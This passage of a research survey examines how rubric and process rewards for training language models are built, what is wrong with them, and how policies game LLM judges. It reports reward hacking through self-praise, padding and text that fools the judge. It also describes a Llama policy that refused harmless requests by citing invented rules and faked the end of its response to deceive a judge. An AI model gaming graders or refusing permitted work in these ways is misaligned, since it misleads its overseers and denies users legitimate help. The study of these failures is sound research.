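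Xie and colleagues found signs of such behaviour in the policy they trained on whole-response rubric scores. Its solutions to the 2025 AIME contained an average of 25.4 self-correction phrases, compared with 0.9 before training, and 48.1% of the solutions looped. The step-wise policy averaged 14.8 such phrases and looped in 26.5% of its solutions.

The paper argues that a whole-response rubric score rewards visible effort, such as rechecking. But its comparison didn't include a policy trained only on answers, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning in general. The paper also claims that no response can raise its overall advantage by gaming the step-wise rubric. This goes too far, because the rubric part of the advantage is on the same scale as the answer part, so a step that fools the judge still gains advantage.

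Human checks of the judges were mostly reassuring. Mang and colleagues reviewed 1,320 of Gemini's rubric scores by hand and found 12 too high and 7 too low, but the rewards came from a smaller model trained to imitate Gemini. Two members of Xie and colleagues' team assessed 664 rubric items from solutions written throughout training. They agreed with the judge 89.3% of the time on whether an item applied and 80.7% of the time on which step it concerned. These figures combine early and late solutions, so they could hide a decline in agreement as the policy learned what the judge accepts.

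Having people examine the trained policy's reasoning is more informative. Mang and colleagues' annotators did this to test how reliable Gemini was as a checker. They found unsound reasoning in 152 of 403 right answers from the answer-trained policy (38%) and 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained one (33%). This is a much smaller improvement than the fall in miracle steps suggests. But the rubric-trained policy gave more right answers with sound reasoning (304 compared with 251), and it may have solved harder problems, where flaws are more likely.

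Gemini was stricter than the annotators and showed no bias towards the rubric-trained policy. It rejected 93 solutions that they considered sound and accepted only 9 that they considered flawed, 8 of them from the answer-trained policy. But Verified Pass@1024 may still be too high for both policies, because one wrongly accepted solution among 1,024 attempts is enough for a problem to count as solved. If Gemini accepts 3% of flawed solutions and its mistakes are independent, it would accept at least one of 50 flawed solutions to a problem 78% of the time.

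Shao and colleagues have the best evidence that their judge detects real rigour. In some tests, the judge that had trained the policy also graded its proofs, so a high score could simply mean that the policy had learned what the judge rewards. For three competitions, however, mathematicians graded the proofs that the judge had ranked highest after a long search. If the judge mainly rewarded the appearance of rigour, the problem should have been worst in these proofs.

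The mathematicians accepted complete solutions to 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam. The policy scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. All the complete solutions had passed 64 separate readings by the judge. The check covers only 24 problems, though, and none of the ordinary proofs that earned rewards during training.

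The Dimension-level Reward Model had the weakest check. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to count right answers with flawed reasoning in the training pairs. It found fewer in pairs chosen by their reward than in pairs chosen by answer checking. GPT-4o didn't assess whether the models trained on these pairs reasoned any better.

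## Checking whether a process reward was derived from outcomes

A judge's reward can depend on results even when its criteria concern only the reasoning. This happens if whoever set the criteria decided what counts as good reasoning by looking at which attempts reached the right answer. The third check is therefore to find out where the criteria came from.

A reward labeled process-level may still be derived from outcomes. Chen and colleagues class the rubrics of RLCER and AutoRubric as process-level, which fairly describes what the rubrics grade, but in both methods final answers help determine the criteria.

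### Criteria chosen because they predict right answers

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLCER, a method in which a model writes rubrics for its own chain of thought. The model attempts a mathematics problem eight times. Given the problem and one of its attempts, it also proposes 5 to 15 criteria, each worth between −5 and 5 points. A separate judge, which training doesn't change, decides whether each attempt meets each criterion.

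One problem asks how many years between 2013 and 10000 consist of four consecutive digits in any order. The correct answer is 149, but the model answered 131. The criteria it proposed included 3 points for setting out the possible digits and limits before counting, and a 2-point penalty for listing numbers by hand instead of using a formula. Both criteria concern the method, and neither mentions 149.

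Results enter when the training code decides which criteria to use. Let $v_k$ be the eight verdicts on criterion $k$ (1 if an attempt meets it, 0 if not), and let $z$ record which of the eight answers are right. The criterion is *valid* if

$$\text{corr}(v_k, z) > 0.2 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{std}(v_k) > 0$$

The second condition removes criteria that every attempt meets or every attempt fails. The reward for attempt $i$ is then

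$$r_i = r_i^{\text{outcome}} + r_i^{\text{cot}}, \qquad r_i^{\text{cot}} = \text{norm}\Big(\sum_{k \text{ valid}} s_k\, v_{k,i}\Big)$$

where $s_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and norm rescales the total so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. The outcome term is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Right answers therefore earn between 1 and 2 and wrong ones between −1 and 0, so good reasoning can never lift a wrong answer above a right one.

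Training also rewards the model for the share of its proposed criteria that turn out to be valid, so the model learns to write criteria that predict correct answers.

With both terms, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 48.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 46.9% for answer checking alone. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9%, compared with 42.1%. The gains weren't uniform, and on a set of medical questions the larger model scored lower with the rubrics (36.5%) than without them (38.3%).

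Sheng and colleagues also trained a model on $r^{\text{cot}}$ alone. Its accuracy on two mathematics contests rose during training, while a model trained on random rewards didn't improve and suddenly got worse after about 200 steps. They concluded that the rubrics provide reliable supervision even without outcome rewards.

But this run still used outcomes, because the validity rule needs to know which answers are right. For criteria with positive points, the rule even guarantees that the reward favours right answers:

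$$\text{Cov}(r^{\text{cot}}, z) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{k \text{ valid}} s_k\, \text{Cov}(v_k, z) > 0$$

Here $D$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible totals. Every term in the sum is positive because the rule discards any criterion without a positive correlation. Attempts with right answers therefore receive a higher average $r^{\text{cot}}$ than attempts with wrong ones whenever at least one criterion is valid. (For penalties, the rule makes sense only if "meeting" the criterion means avoiding the fault, which isn't stated in the published formulas.) A run that kept the criteria but dropped the validity rule would have been a better test than random rewards.

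The rule also lets in criteria by chance. Suppose four of the eight answers are right, and four of the eight attempts meet a criterion that has nothing to do with correctness. The correlation will exceed 0.2 in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 24% of the time. If all eight answers are wrong, the correlation is undefined and no criterion can qualify. The rubrics then can't separate better reasoning from worse on problems the model never solves, where feedback on reasoning would be most useful.

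Some evidence suggests that the criteria describe causes of success and not just side effects. When the researchers put them in the prompt as hints, the model's accuracy improved. But the model writes the criteria after reading an attempt at the same problem, so the hints may also give away part of a solution.

### Criteria copied from successful attempts

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; an earlier version was called AutoRubric-R1V) builds rubrics from the steps that successful attempts have in common. The policy answers questions about images, many of them mathematical. In one question, a folding door made of rhombuses with sides of 0.4 is 8.0 wide, and the policy has to find the number of rhombuses. One attempt correctly calculated 8.0/0.4 = 20, halved it without justification, added 1 to get 11, and then gave 20 as its final answer. A reward that checks only the final answer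 would give this attempt full marks.

To build the rubrics, the researchers first trained the policy briefly on final answers and had it attempt each problem eight times. If more than three attempts were right, another language model compared them and listed the steps they shared. This produced rubrics for 67% of the 38,870 training problems, averaging 3.5 criteria each. The other problems, including those the policy rarely solved, had no rubric.

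During training, a judge checks which criteria a new solution meets. The reward is

$$r_i = \lambda\, r_i^{\text{ans}} + (1 - \lambda)\, r_i^{\text{rubric}}$$

where $r_i^{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, $r_i^{\text{rubric}}$ is the fraction of criteria met, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The paper doesn't give the value of $\lambda$.

Jia and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy and "strict accuracy", which also requires the final answer to match the conclusion of the written reasoning. These are averages over five benchmarks:

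| Training reward | Accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checking only | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| Answer checking and a judge without rubrics | 53.1% | 49.4% |
| Answer checking and a judge with rubrics | 55.3% | 53.2% |

The rubrics reduced the gap between the two measures from 6.7 points to 2.0. The policy's reasoning therefore contradicted its answers less often, though reasoning can match an answer and still contain a bad step. GPT-4o, which also graded samples for calculation errors and logical gaps, rated the rubric-trained policy's reasoning higher.

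How often a step appears in successful attempts is a rough guide to whether a solution needs it. All eight attempts come from one model, so they may share its habits as well as the necessary steps. The researchers told the model that wrote the rubrics to leave out incorrect calculations, even common ones. That instruction adds a standard other than success, but a rubric could still include a correct step that another method wouldn't need.

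A sound but unusual solution can lose out as a result. The judge accepts equivalent formulas, but its instructions require any calculation named in the rubric to appear explicitly in the solution. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a rubric has three criteria. Four invented solutions might score as follows:

| Solution | Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from answer checking alone |
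|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: usual method | Right | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.90 | +0.58 |
| B: usual method | Right | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.90 | +0.58 |
| C: sound, unusual method | Right | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | −0.30 | +0.58 |
| D: usual method, slip at the end | Wrong | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | −1.51 | −1.73 |

Training would discourage C even though its answer and reasoning are right. C could still score above average in a group with more failures. Jia and colleagues report no test of how often sound alternatives lose credit. The Rubric Reward Model paper tried to avoid this problem by asking for rubrics that accept any valid method.

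### A final verdict spread over the text

In Grad2Reward, Zhang and colleagues divide a judge's single verdict on a finished response among its tokens. Each token's reward therefore depends on the finished response, even though the method doesn't derive its criteria from right answers.

When a response meets a criterion, the training code calculates the shares as follows:

$$b_t = g_t^{\top} e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\exp(b_k/\tau)}, \qquad r_t = \alpha_t\, r$$

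$e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ inside the judge, and $g_t$ measures how small changes to those numbers would affect the log-probability of the verdict. Their product, $b_t$, estimates the token's influence. The second formula turns the influences into shares $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1, and $\tau$ controls how evenly they are spread. Each token receives its share of the criterion's reward $r$, so the token rewards always add up to the original verdict.

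Every share is positive, so a sentence that pushed the judge towards the opposite verdict still gets some of the reward, only less of it. If the response fails the criterion, no token gets any reward for that criterion, so the rewards can't show which sentence caused the failure.

The method also credits each token with its own share plus the shares of all later tokens, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose four sentences have shares of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Their credits are 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, so the first sentence gets the most credit even though its share is as small as the last one's. This also rules out foresight approval, since early text earns credit for what follows.

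The method seems to make training more effective. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.5% on HealthBench, compared with 39.5% when every token received the same credit. It also reached a given score in roughly half as many training steps. The way the reward is divided matters, because two versions that used only the size of $g_t$ scored 38.7% and 38.0%, slightly worse than not dividing it. These results show that the judge's internal calculations can help to assign credit, but not that the judge assessed the steps.

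### Why frequent feedback isn't the same as process feedback

Whether a reward counts as process supervision depends on what the feedback is about, not how much of it there is. Still, researchers often treat a *dense* reward, one that gives the policy a lot of signal to learn from, as a sign of process supervision. Chen and colleagues, for example, describe rubrics as dense signals that provide process-level guidance.

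In an extreme case, a developer could split the reward for a right answer equally among a response's 500 tokens. The policy would receive 500 rewards, but the final answer would determine all of them, so this would not be step feedback, which requires a separate judgement for each reward.

"Dense" can also mean that a reward takes many values instead of just pass or fail. This is the main meaning in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a study from the investment company Vanguard. Bansal, Amer and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. A search system then finds passages and another model uses them to write the answer, but training doesn't change either of these.

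The reward is $R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{expert}}$. $R_{\text{retrieval}}$ mostly measures how highly the search ranks passages that contain the answer. For $R_{\text{expert}}$, a judge scores the query from 0 to 2 on four weighted criteria: preserving the user's intent (0.35), keeping the important names and terms (0.25), being specific (0.25), and being a clean single-line query (0.15).

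These criteria grade an intermediate action of the whole agent, since the user did not ask for a search query. But the query is also the complete output of the model being trained, and the judge sees only the question and the query, not any reasoning behind it. The reward gives one score to one finished output, so it is outcome supervision in the step-feedback sense. On Ought's spectrum, it is closer to process supervision, because the query writer has a job that people understand and the expert criteria train it to do that job.

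Results also shaped these criteria. For about 100 queries, experts labelled whether the retrieved passages answered the question and explained why the query did well or badly. The researchers turned these explanations into the rubric, then checked that its scores agreed with held-out expert labels.

The study gives good evidence that density alone isn't enough. The table shows how often the top three passages included one with the answer, and how many groups of queries had any differences in reward to learn from:

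| Reward | Groups with a signal | Answer in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | n/a | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded retrieval only | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded retrieval and expert rubric ($a = 0.85$) | 44.6% | 74.0% |

Graded retrieval produced over six times as many useful groups for training as pass-or-fail scoring, but the resulting queries were no better than the users' original questions. The expert rubric added few useful groups but improved the searches. The researchers replaced groups without a signal in every run except the pass-or-fail one, which makes comparisons with that run less reliable but doesn't affect the comparison between the two graded rewards.

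### Outcome supervision at one remove, or a tested method?

These rewards can be read as outcome supervision with an extra step. If developers keep criteria only because they predict right answers, they will keep those that reward bad habits when these predict right answers, and drop those that reward sound habits when these don't. The rubric then measures success indirectly and inherits any faults in how the developer measures it.

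On the other reading, the rewards supervise process by a standard that someone has tested against evidence. For example, hospitals require surgeons to wash their hands because it prevents infections. An inspector who checks for hand-washing is still checking how surgeons work, even though the rule is based on evidence about infections.

The hospital example also suggests how to choose between the readings. The inspector's standard came from earlier patients, but a surgeon who washed her hands gets credit even if today's patient develops an infection. The choice depends on whether the result of *this* attempt can change the reward for the work that led to it. A developer can test this by changing the result but not the reasoning, then scoring the attempt again.

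RLCER fails this test even without its outcome term. Suppose three of eight attempts reach the right answer and four meet a criterion, including two of the correct ones. The correlation is 0.26, so the criterion counts toward the reward. If one of those two correct attempts had ended with a slip in the last line, the correlation would be zero and the criterion would no longer count for any of the eight. A sound step can lose its reward because of a later mistake, sometimes in a different attempt. Among wrong answers, attempts that meet the valid criteria still score higher than those that don't, so the reward doesn't depend only on outcomes, but it is best described as indirect outcome supervision.

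The other rewards differ in how they treat good work that ends badly:

| Part of the reward | How results shape the standard | Credit for sound work with a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| RLCER's reasoning reward | The same eight answers decide which criteria count | Some, if the criteria remain valid |
| AutoRubric's rubric reward | Earlier right answers supply the criteria | Yes, for steps that match the rubric |
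| Grad2Reward's token rewards | The verdict on the whole response decides every share | None from a criterion that the response fails |
| The expert rubric for search queries | Experts' labels for earlier searches shaped and tested the criteria | Yes, in full |

AutoRubric's rubric part mostly passes this check, because its criteria are fixed before the main training begins. Solution D above gets credit for its two correct steps despite the wrong answer. But D's overall advantage is negative, so the update still makes those steps less likely. To avoid this, developers would have to reward each step separately, as Xie and colleagues did.

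Some developers withhold credit when the answer is wrong. According to Chen and colleagues, LongTraceRL gives its rubric reward only to correct responses, to rank the reasoning behind right answers without encouraging guesses. This may be sensible engineering, but a sound step gets no rubric reward if the final answer is wrong.

The expert rubric for search queries best fits the second reading. Its score for a query stays the same whether the search succeeds or fails, although the retrieval part of the reward changes. Another result suggests that the policy learned something about queries, not just how to satisfy one measure. Bansal and colleagues trained some policies with retrieval scored on the top ten passages, then tested them on the top three. The one trained without the rubric did 3.0 points worse than policies trained on the top three, while those trained with it did at most 0.4 points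 worse. Each figure comes from a single run.

Passing the test doesn't make a standard good, since a rubric fixed in advance can still include a habit that correlated with success without causing it. A useful second test is whether the standard gives credit to sound but unusual methods, as one based on validity should. A standard based on resemblance to past successes may reject them.

The origin of a standard also matters more when the measure of success is easier to fake. A right answer in mathematics is hard to fake, so criteria that predict it will often describe good reasoning. If success means high user ratings, the criteria that predict it could include flattery, and a rubric built from them would reward flattery as good method. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether their approach works outside tasks with checkable answers.

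## Testing whether persuasive text can win the score

A judge may score a response partly on how it sounds, so it can reward flattery that no criterion includes. The fourth check is whether the reward depends on the work or only on the judge's impression of it. A criterion such as "explains why the first correction should be partial" supervises the explanation only if a response can't pass just by sounding like an explanation.

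### Splitting a score into quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $B(y)$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Noise raises and lowers scores at random, so it slows training without favouring any kind of text. Training can amplify the biases, though, because they consistently favour the same kinds of text. On this account, reward hacking occurs when average $B$ rises while average true quality stays level or falls.

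Nobody can observe these parts separately in ordinary training, so the researchers built a setting in which they controlled the bias. An ordinary judge scored each response against its rubric, and a bonus judge added 0.5 if the response had one particular feature. Suppose the ordinary judge gives a careful response 0.8 and a poor one 0.4. If the bonus is for self-praise and only the poor response contains it, the poor response scores higher, at 0.9.

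Wang and colleagues used this method to train Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health tasks. They tested four features on each type of task, one per run: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus, and the total score kept rising while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were blessings in instruction following and the format in health, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features there.

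The next table shows when hacking began and how each model scored on a separate benchmark for its task, IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for health:

| Rewarded feature | Task | Step when hacking began | Benchmark score | Score after training with no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Format | Instructions | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
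| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| Blessings | Health | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. The researchers link when each feature appeared to how often it accompanied good work in the first 60 steps. Self-praise was less common in good responses than in bad ones, so ordinary training did little to encourage it, and the policy took longer to start earning the bonus. This explanation is tentative because there were only six runs.

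Some benchmarks did not show the damage. On Arena-Hard, which uses a language model to compare answers, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored higher (10.5) than the model trained with no bonus (8.5).

The experiment shows that a policy will often find and exploit a bias. It doesn't measure how biased ordinary judges are, because the researchers chose the bias and its size.

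### Measuring false credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the errors that judges make without any added bonus. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and one of them was lead author on *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and on science questions, with one run using a weak judge and one using a strong judge for each subject. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which *Rubrics as Rewards* also used, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

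A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but their verdicts never affected training. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with it on 92% of both.

To separate real learning from false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had only just begun to credit. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that all three reference judges reject:

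$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{j \in C_t} w_j\, u_j}{\sum_{j \in C_t} w_j}$$

$C_t$ is the set of criteria, across all the test prompts, that the training judge credits at checkpoint $t$ but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $u_j$ is 1 if every reference judge rejects it and 0 otherwise.

Here is an invented prompt with five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, last checkpoint | Training judge, now | Reference judges who accept it |
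|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| B | 1.0 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| C | 0.7 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| D | 0.7 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| E | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |

Criteria A to D are newly credited and have a total weight of 3.4. The panel unanimously rejects B and D, which together weigh 1.7, so the exploitation rate is 50%. C doesn't count as false credit because one reference judge accepts it. If a majority were enough to reject a criterion, the rate would be 71%. E is also false credit, but the formula leaves it out because the policy already had that credit.

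With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

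The exploitation rate can also rise without any new exploitation. Suppose random errors by the judge produce 60 false new credits between each checkpoint and the next. If genuine new credits fall from 90 to 30 as the policy runs out of things to learn, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. But random errors don't explain why the weak judge's total score kept rising. In the medical run, the panel's score for the policy rose from 25% to 38% by step 250, then fell to 36% by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

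Scores on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in this training, showed a similar decline. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain, although the paper reports a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450.

Part of the 15–28% false credit that remains under the strong judge may be ordinary disagreement between judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on a separate set of responses, using an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. In medicine, the strong judge scored 80.2 and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so by this measure the panel was no better than the judge it was checking.

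### Three kinds of judge error

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases of false credit, then sorted the explanations. The examples in this table are invented:

| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for meeting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and the reason for it, but the response gives only the dose |
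| Treating something implied as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | The response says to correct the acidity slowly, and the judge infers a warning about overcorrection |
| Accepting a related point instead of the exact one | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a particular formula, but the response discusses acid–base balance in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy could earn this credit without flattery, by writing text close enough to the requirement that a lenient judge would infer the rest.

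This is a particular problem for method criteria, because a sentence that mentions a calculation can look much like one that performs it. A judge that fills in missing steps gives credit for reasoning the policy never wrote.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether a strong judge is enough. They had the reference panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

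The judges without rubrics also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is probably because the rubrics mostly reward a response for mentioning something. When the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria, those that reward including a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Rubric writers who can list the facts a good answer should include still can't list every way an answer might be misleading, repetitive or off the point.

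When a criterion rewards mentioning something, the policy can often satisfy it by adding a sentence, whether the criterion concerns the result, the method or the presentation. During training, the policy's average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The weighted share of these presence criteria that it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

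Longer responses also contained more false claims. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria made more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The policy apparently made more mistakes mainly because it said more. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test whether training a policy on a rubric with more penalties would help.

The judges without rubrics may also have overstated the original model's advantage, because their instructions weren't neutral. They were told to score a response listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That may be good advice, but it penalises the style that the rubric had encouraged. On HealthBench questions, these judges still favoured the original, but by much less. They preferred it in 57% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and gave it an overall rating only 0.24 points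 higher.

### When the reference judge is fooled too

A reference judge can detect false credit only if the policy's text doesn't mislead it as well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the text misled the reference judge. They compared *reasoning judges*, which write out an analysis before scoring, with judges that score immediately.

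The researchers, most of them at Meta, used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores. The reasoning judges among them also learned to imitate the reference judge's written analysis. Each smaller judge then supplied the reward for training several policies for up to 1,200 steps.

Nearly all the policies eventually got close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. Their scores from the reference judge differed greatly:

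| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge before policy training | Reference judge's score for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Ended low |
| The same, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Ended low |
| 8 billion, reasoning, but never shown the reference judge's analysis | 86.0 | Ended low |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 85.9 | Ended high |
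| 8 billion, reasoning | 89.3 | Ended high |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses poorly predicted how well it would work in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but policies trained on its scores ended up with low reference scores. Rubrics improved the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement but didn't prevent this. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the decline in reference scores.

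Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to deceive the reference judge, which made its scores rise sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem until the researchers read the policies' outputs. One Llama policy refused harmless requests by citing invented rules, added text that imitated the end of the response, and then praised its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 examples, and all of them followed this pattern. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against such text, but the judge still failed to recognize the trick.

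The same outputs also misled another model, GPT-4.1. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's outputs to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. That put an 8-billion-parameter model ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, two of the leading models of 2025. The policy scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses scored 86.2%. Policies based on Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

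One plausible explanation is that a judge trained to imitate the reference judge's analysis also inherits its weaknesses. Text that earns an undeserved high score from the small judge would then earn one from the large judge too. This would explain why reasoning judges that weren't trained on the analysis produced low reference scores, though the experiment didn't test the explanation directly. This possibility is a reason to choose reference judges that weren't used to build the training judge, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, and to have people read a sample of high-scoring responses.

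### Telling persuasion from a badly written rubric

Poor work can get a high score in two ways. The response may persuade the judge to credit a criterion it doesn't meet, as when a medical answer only hints at a warning but gets credit for stating it. Or the rubric may be badly written, so that meeting its criteria doesn't make the response better, as when an answer buries the right dose under twenty accurate but irrelevant facts that each earn a point.

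Developers can tell them apart by scoring the same responses in three ways as training proceeds:

| Training judge's score | Reference judges' score, with the rubric | Reference judges' rating, without the rubric | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Level or falling | Level or falling | The training judge gives false credit |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The rubric leaves out something important |
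| Rises | Rises | Rises | The work has improved, or the text fools every judge |

As the last row shows, language models alone can't tell real improvement from text that fools every judge. That takes people or a result that software can measure. A run can also have both faults, as the runs that trained policies with the weak judge did.

### Remedies for a judge that gives false credit

In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing the weak judge with the strong one cut false credit to about a seventh of its previous level. It also reduced the loss of overall quality, judged without the rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons against the original model.

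Stronger judges cost more to run, and developers can't choose a judge by accuracy alone. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared two judges that check mathematics answers against a reference answer. On the policy's ordinary answers, one judge was 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, policies learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge was easier to fool with certain kinds of empty text, and the accuracy test included little text of that kind.

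Lyu and colleagues use this observation to predict which weakness a policy will exploit first. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They therefore calculate a trick's *exposure*, the number of times per training step that it should earn a reward:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the untrained policy's responses that use the trick, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 4% of responses and has an FPR of 30% has an exposure of about 3.1, compared with about 0.7 for one that appears in 0.3% of responses and has an FPR of 90%. The policy should find the more common trick first, even though the judge accepts the rarer one more often.

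The researchers tested 14 kinds of empty response, such as bare claims to be correct, in 36 training runs with seven judges. Policies exploited a weakness in 12 runs, and the first trick they used was always the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the trick by false-positive rate alone would have been right in only 6 of those 12 runs, and choosing by frequency alone in only 2. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one trick, and their recorded predictions of which trick would succeed next were correct in three.

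All the exploitation happened on hard problems, because GRPO gives a response that fools the judge a large advantage when most of its group fails. Early in training, the judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems, and each accepted response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted about two-thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8.

A developer can use this method before training by sampling the untrained policy, testing the judge on the tricks that appear, and fixing the ones with the highest exposure. But the evidence comes from one small policy that almost never used these tricks until the researchers taught it to. The method also can't predict a trick that nobody thought to list, and it predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a trick that fooled the judge more often later replaced it. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for rubric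 judges, where false credit often comes from text that is nearly right rather than empty.

Developers can also watch for problems during training, using a measure from Mahmoud and colleagues that needs no reference judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how much less probable those answers would be if the policy saw only the question. This gap shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so it gave a usable signal for when to stop training. The weak judge's own score gave no such signal. The measure does not show whether the rubric itself is good.

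Wang and colleagues instead had an AI agent search the training logs for changes in style. Without access to the ordinary judge's separate score, the agent detected hacking in all six affected runs and estimated when it began with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of those runs.

### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, change the reward instead of the judge. At each training step, they remove a random share of the rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest:

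$$\tilde{r}(x, y; m) = \frac{\sum_{j} m_j\, w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j} m_j\, w_j}$$

$m_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ is kept and 0 if it is dropped. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. This is meant to stop a shortcut that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a neat summary to appear "well organized", from earning a reward every time.

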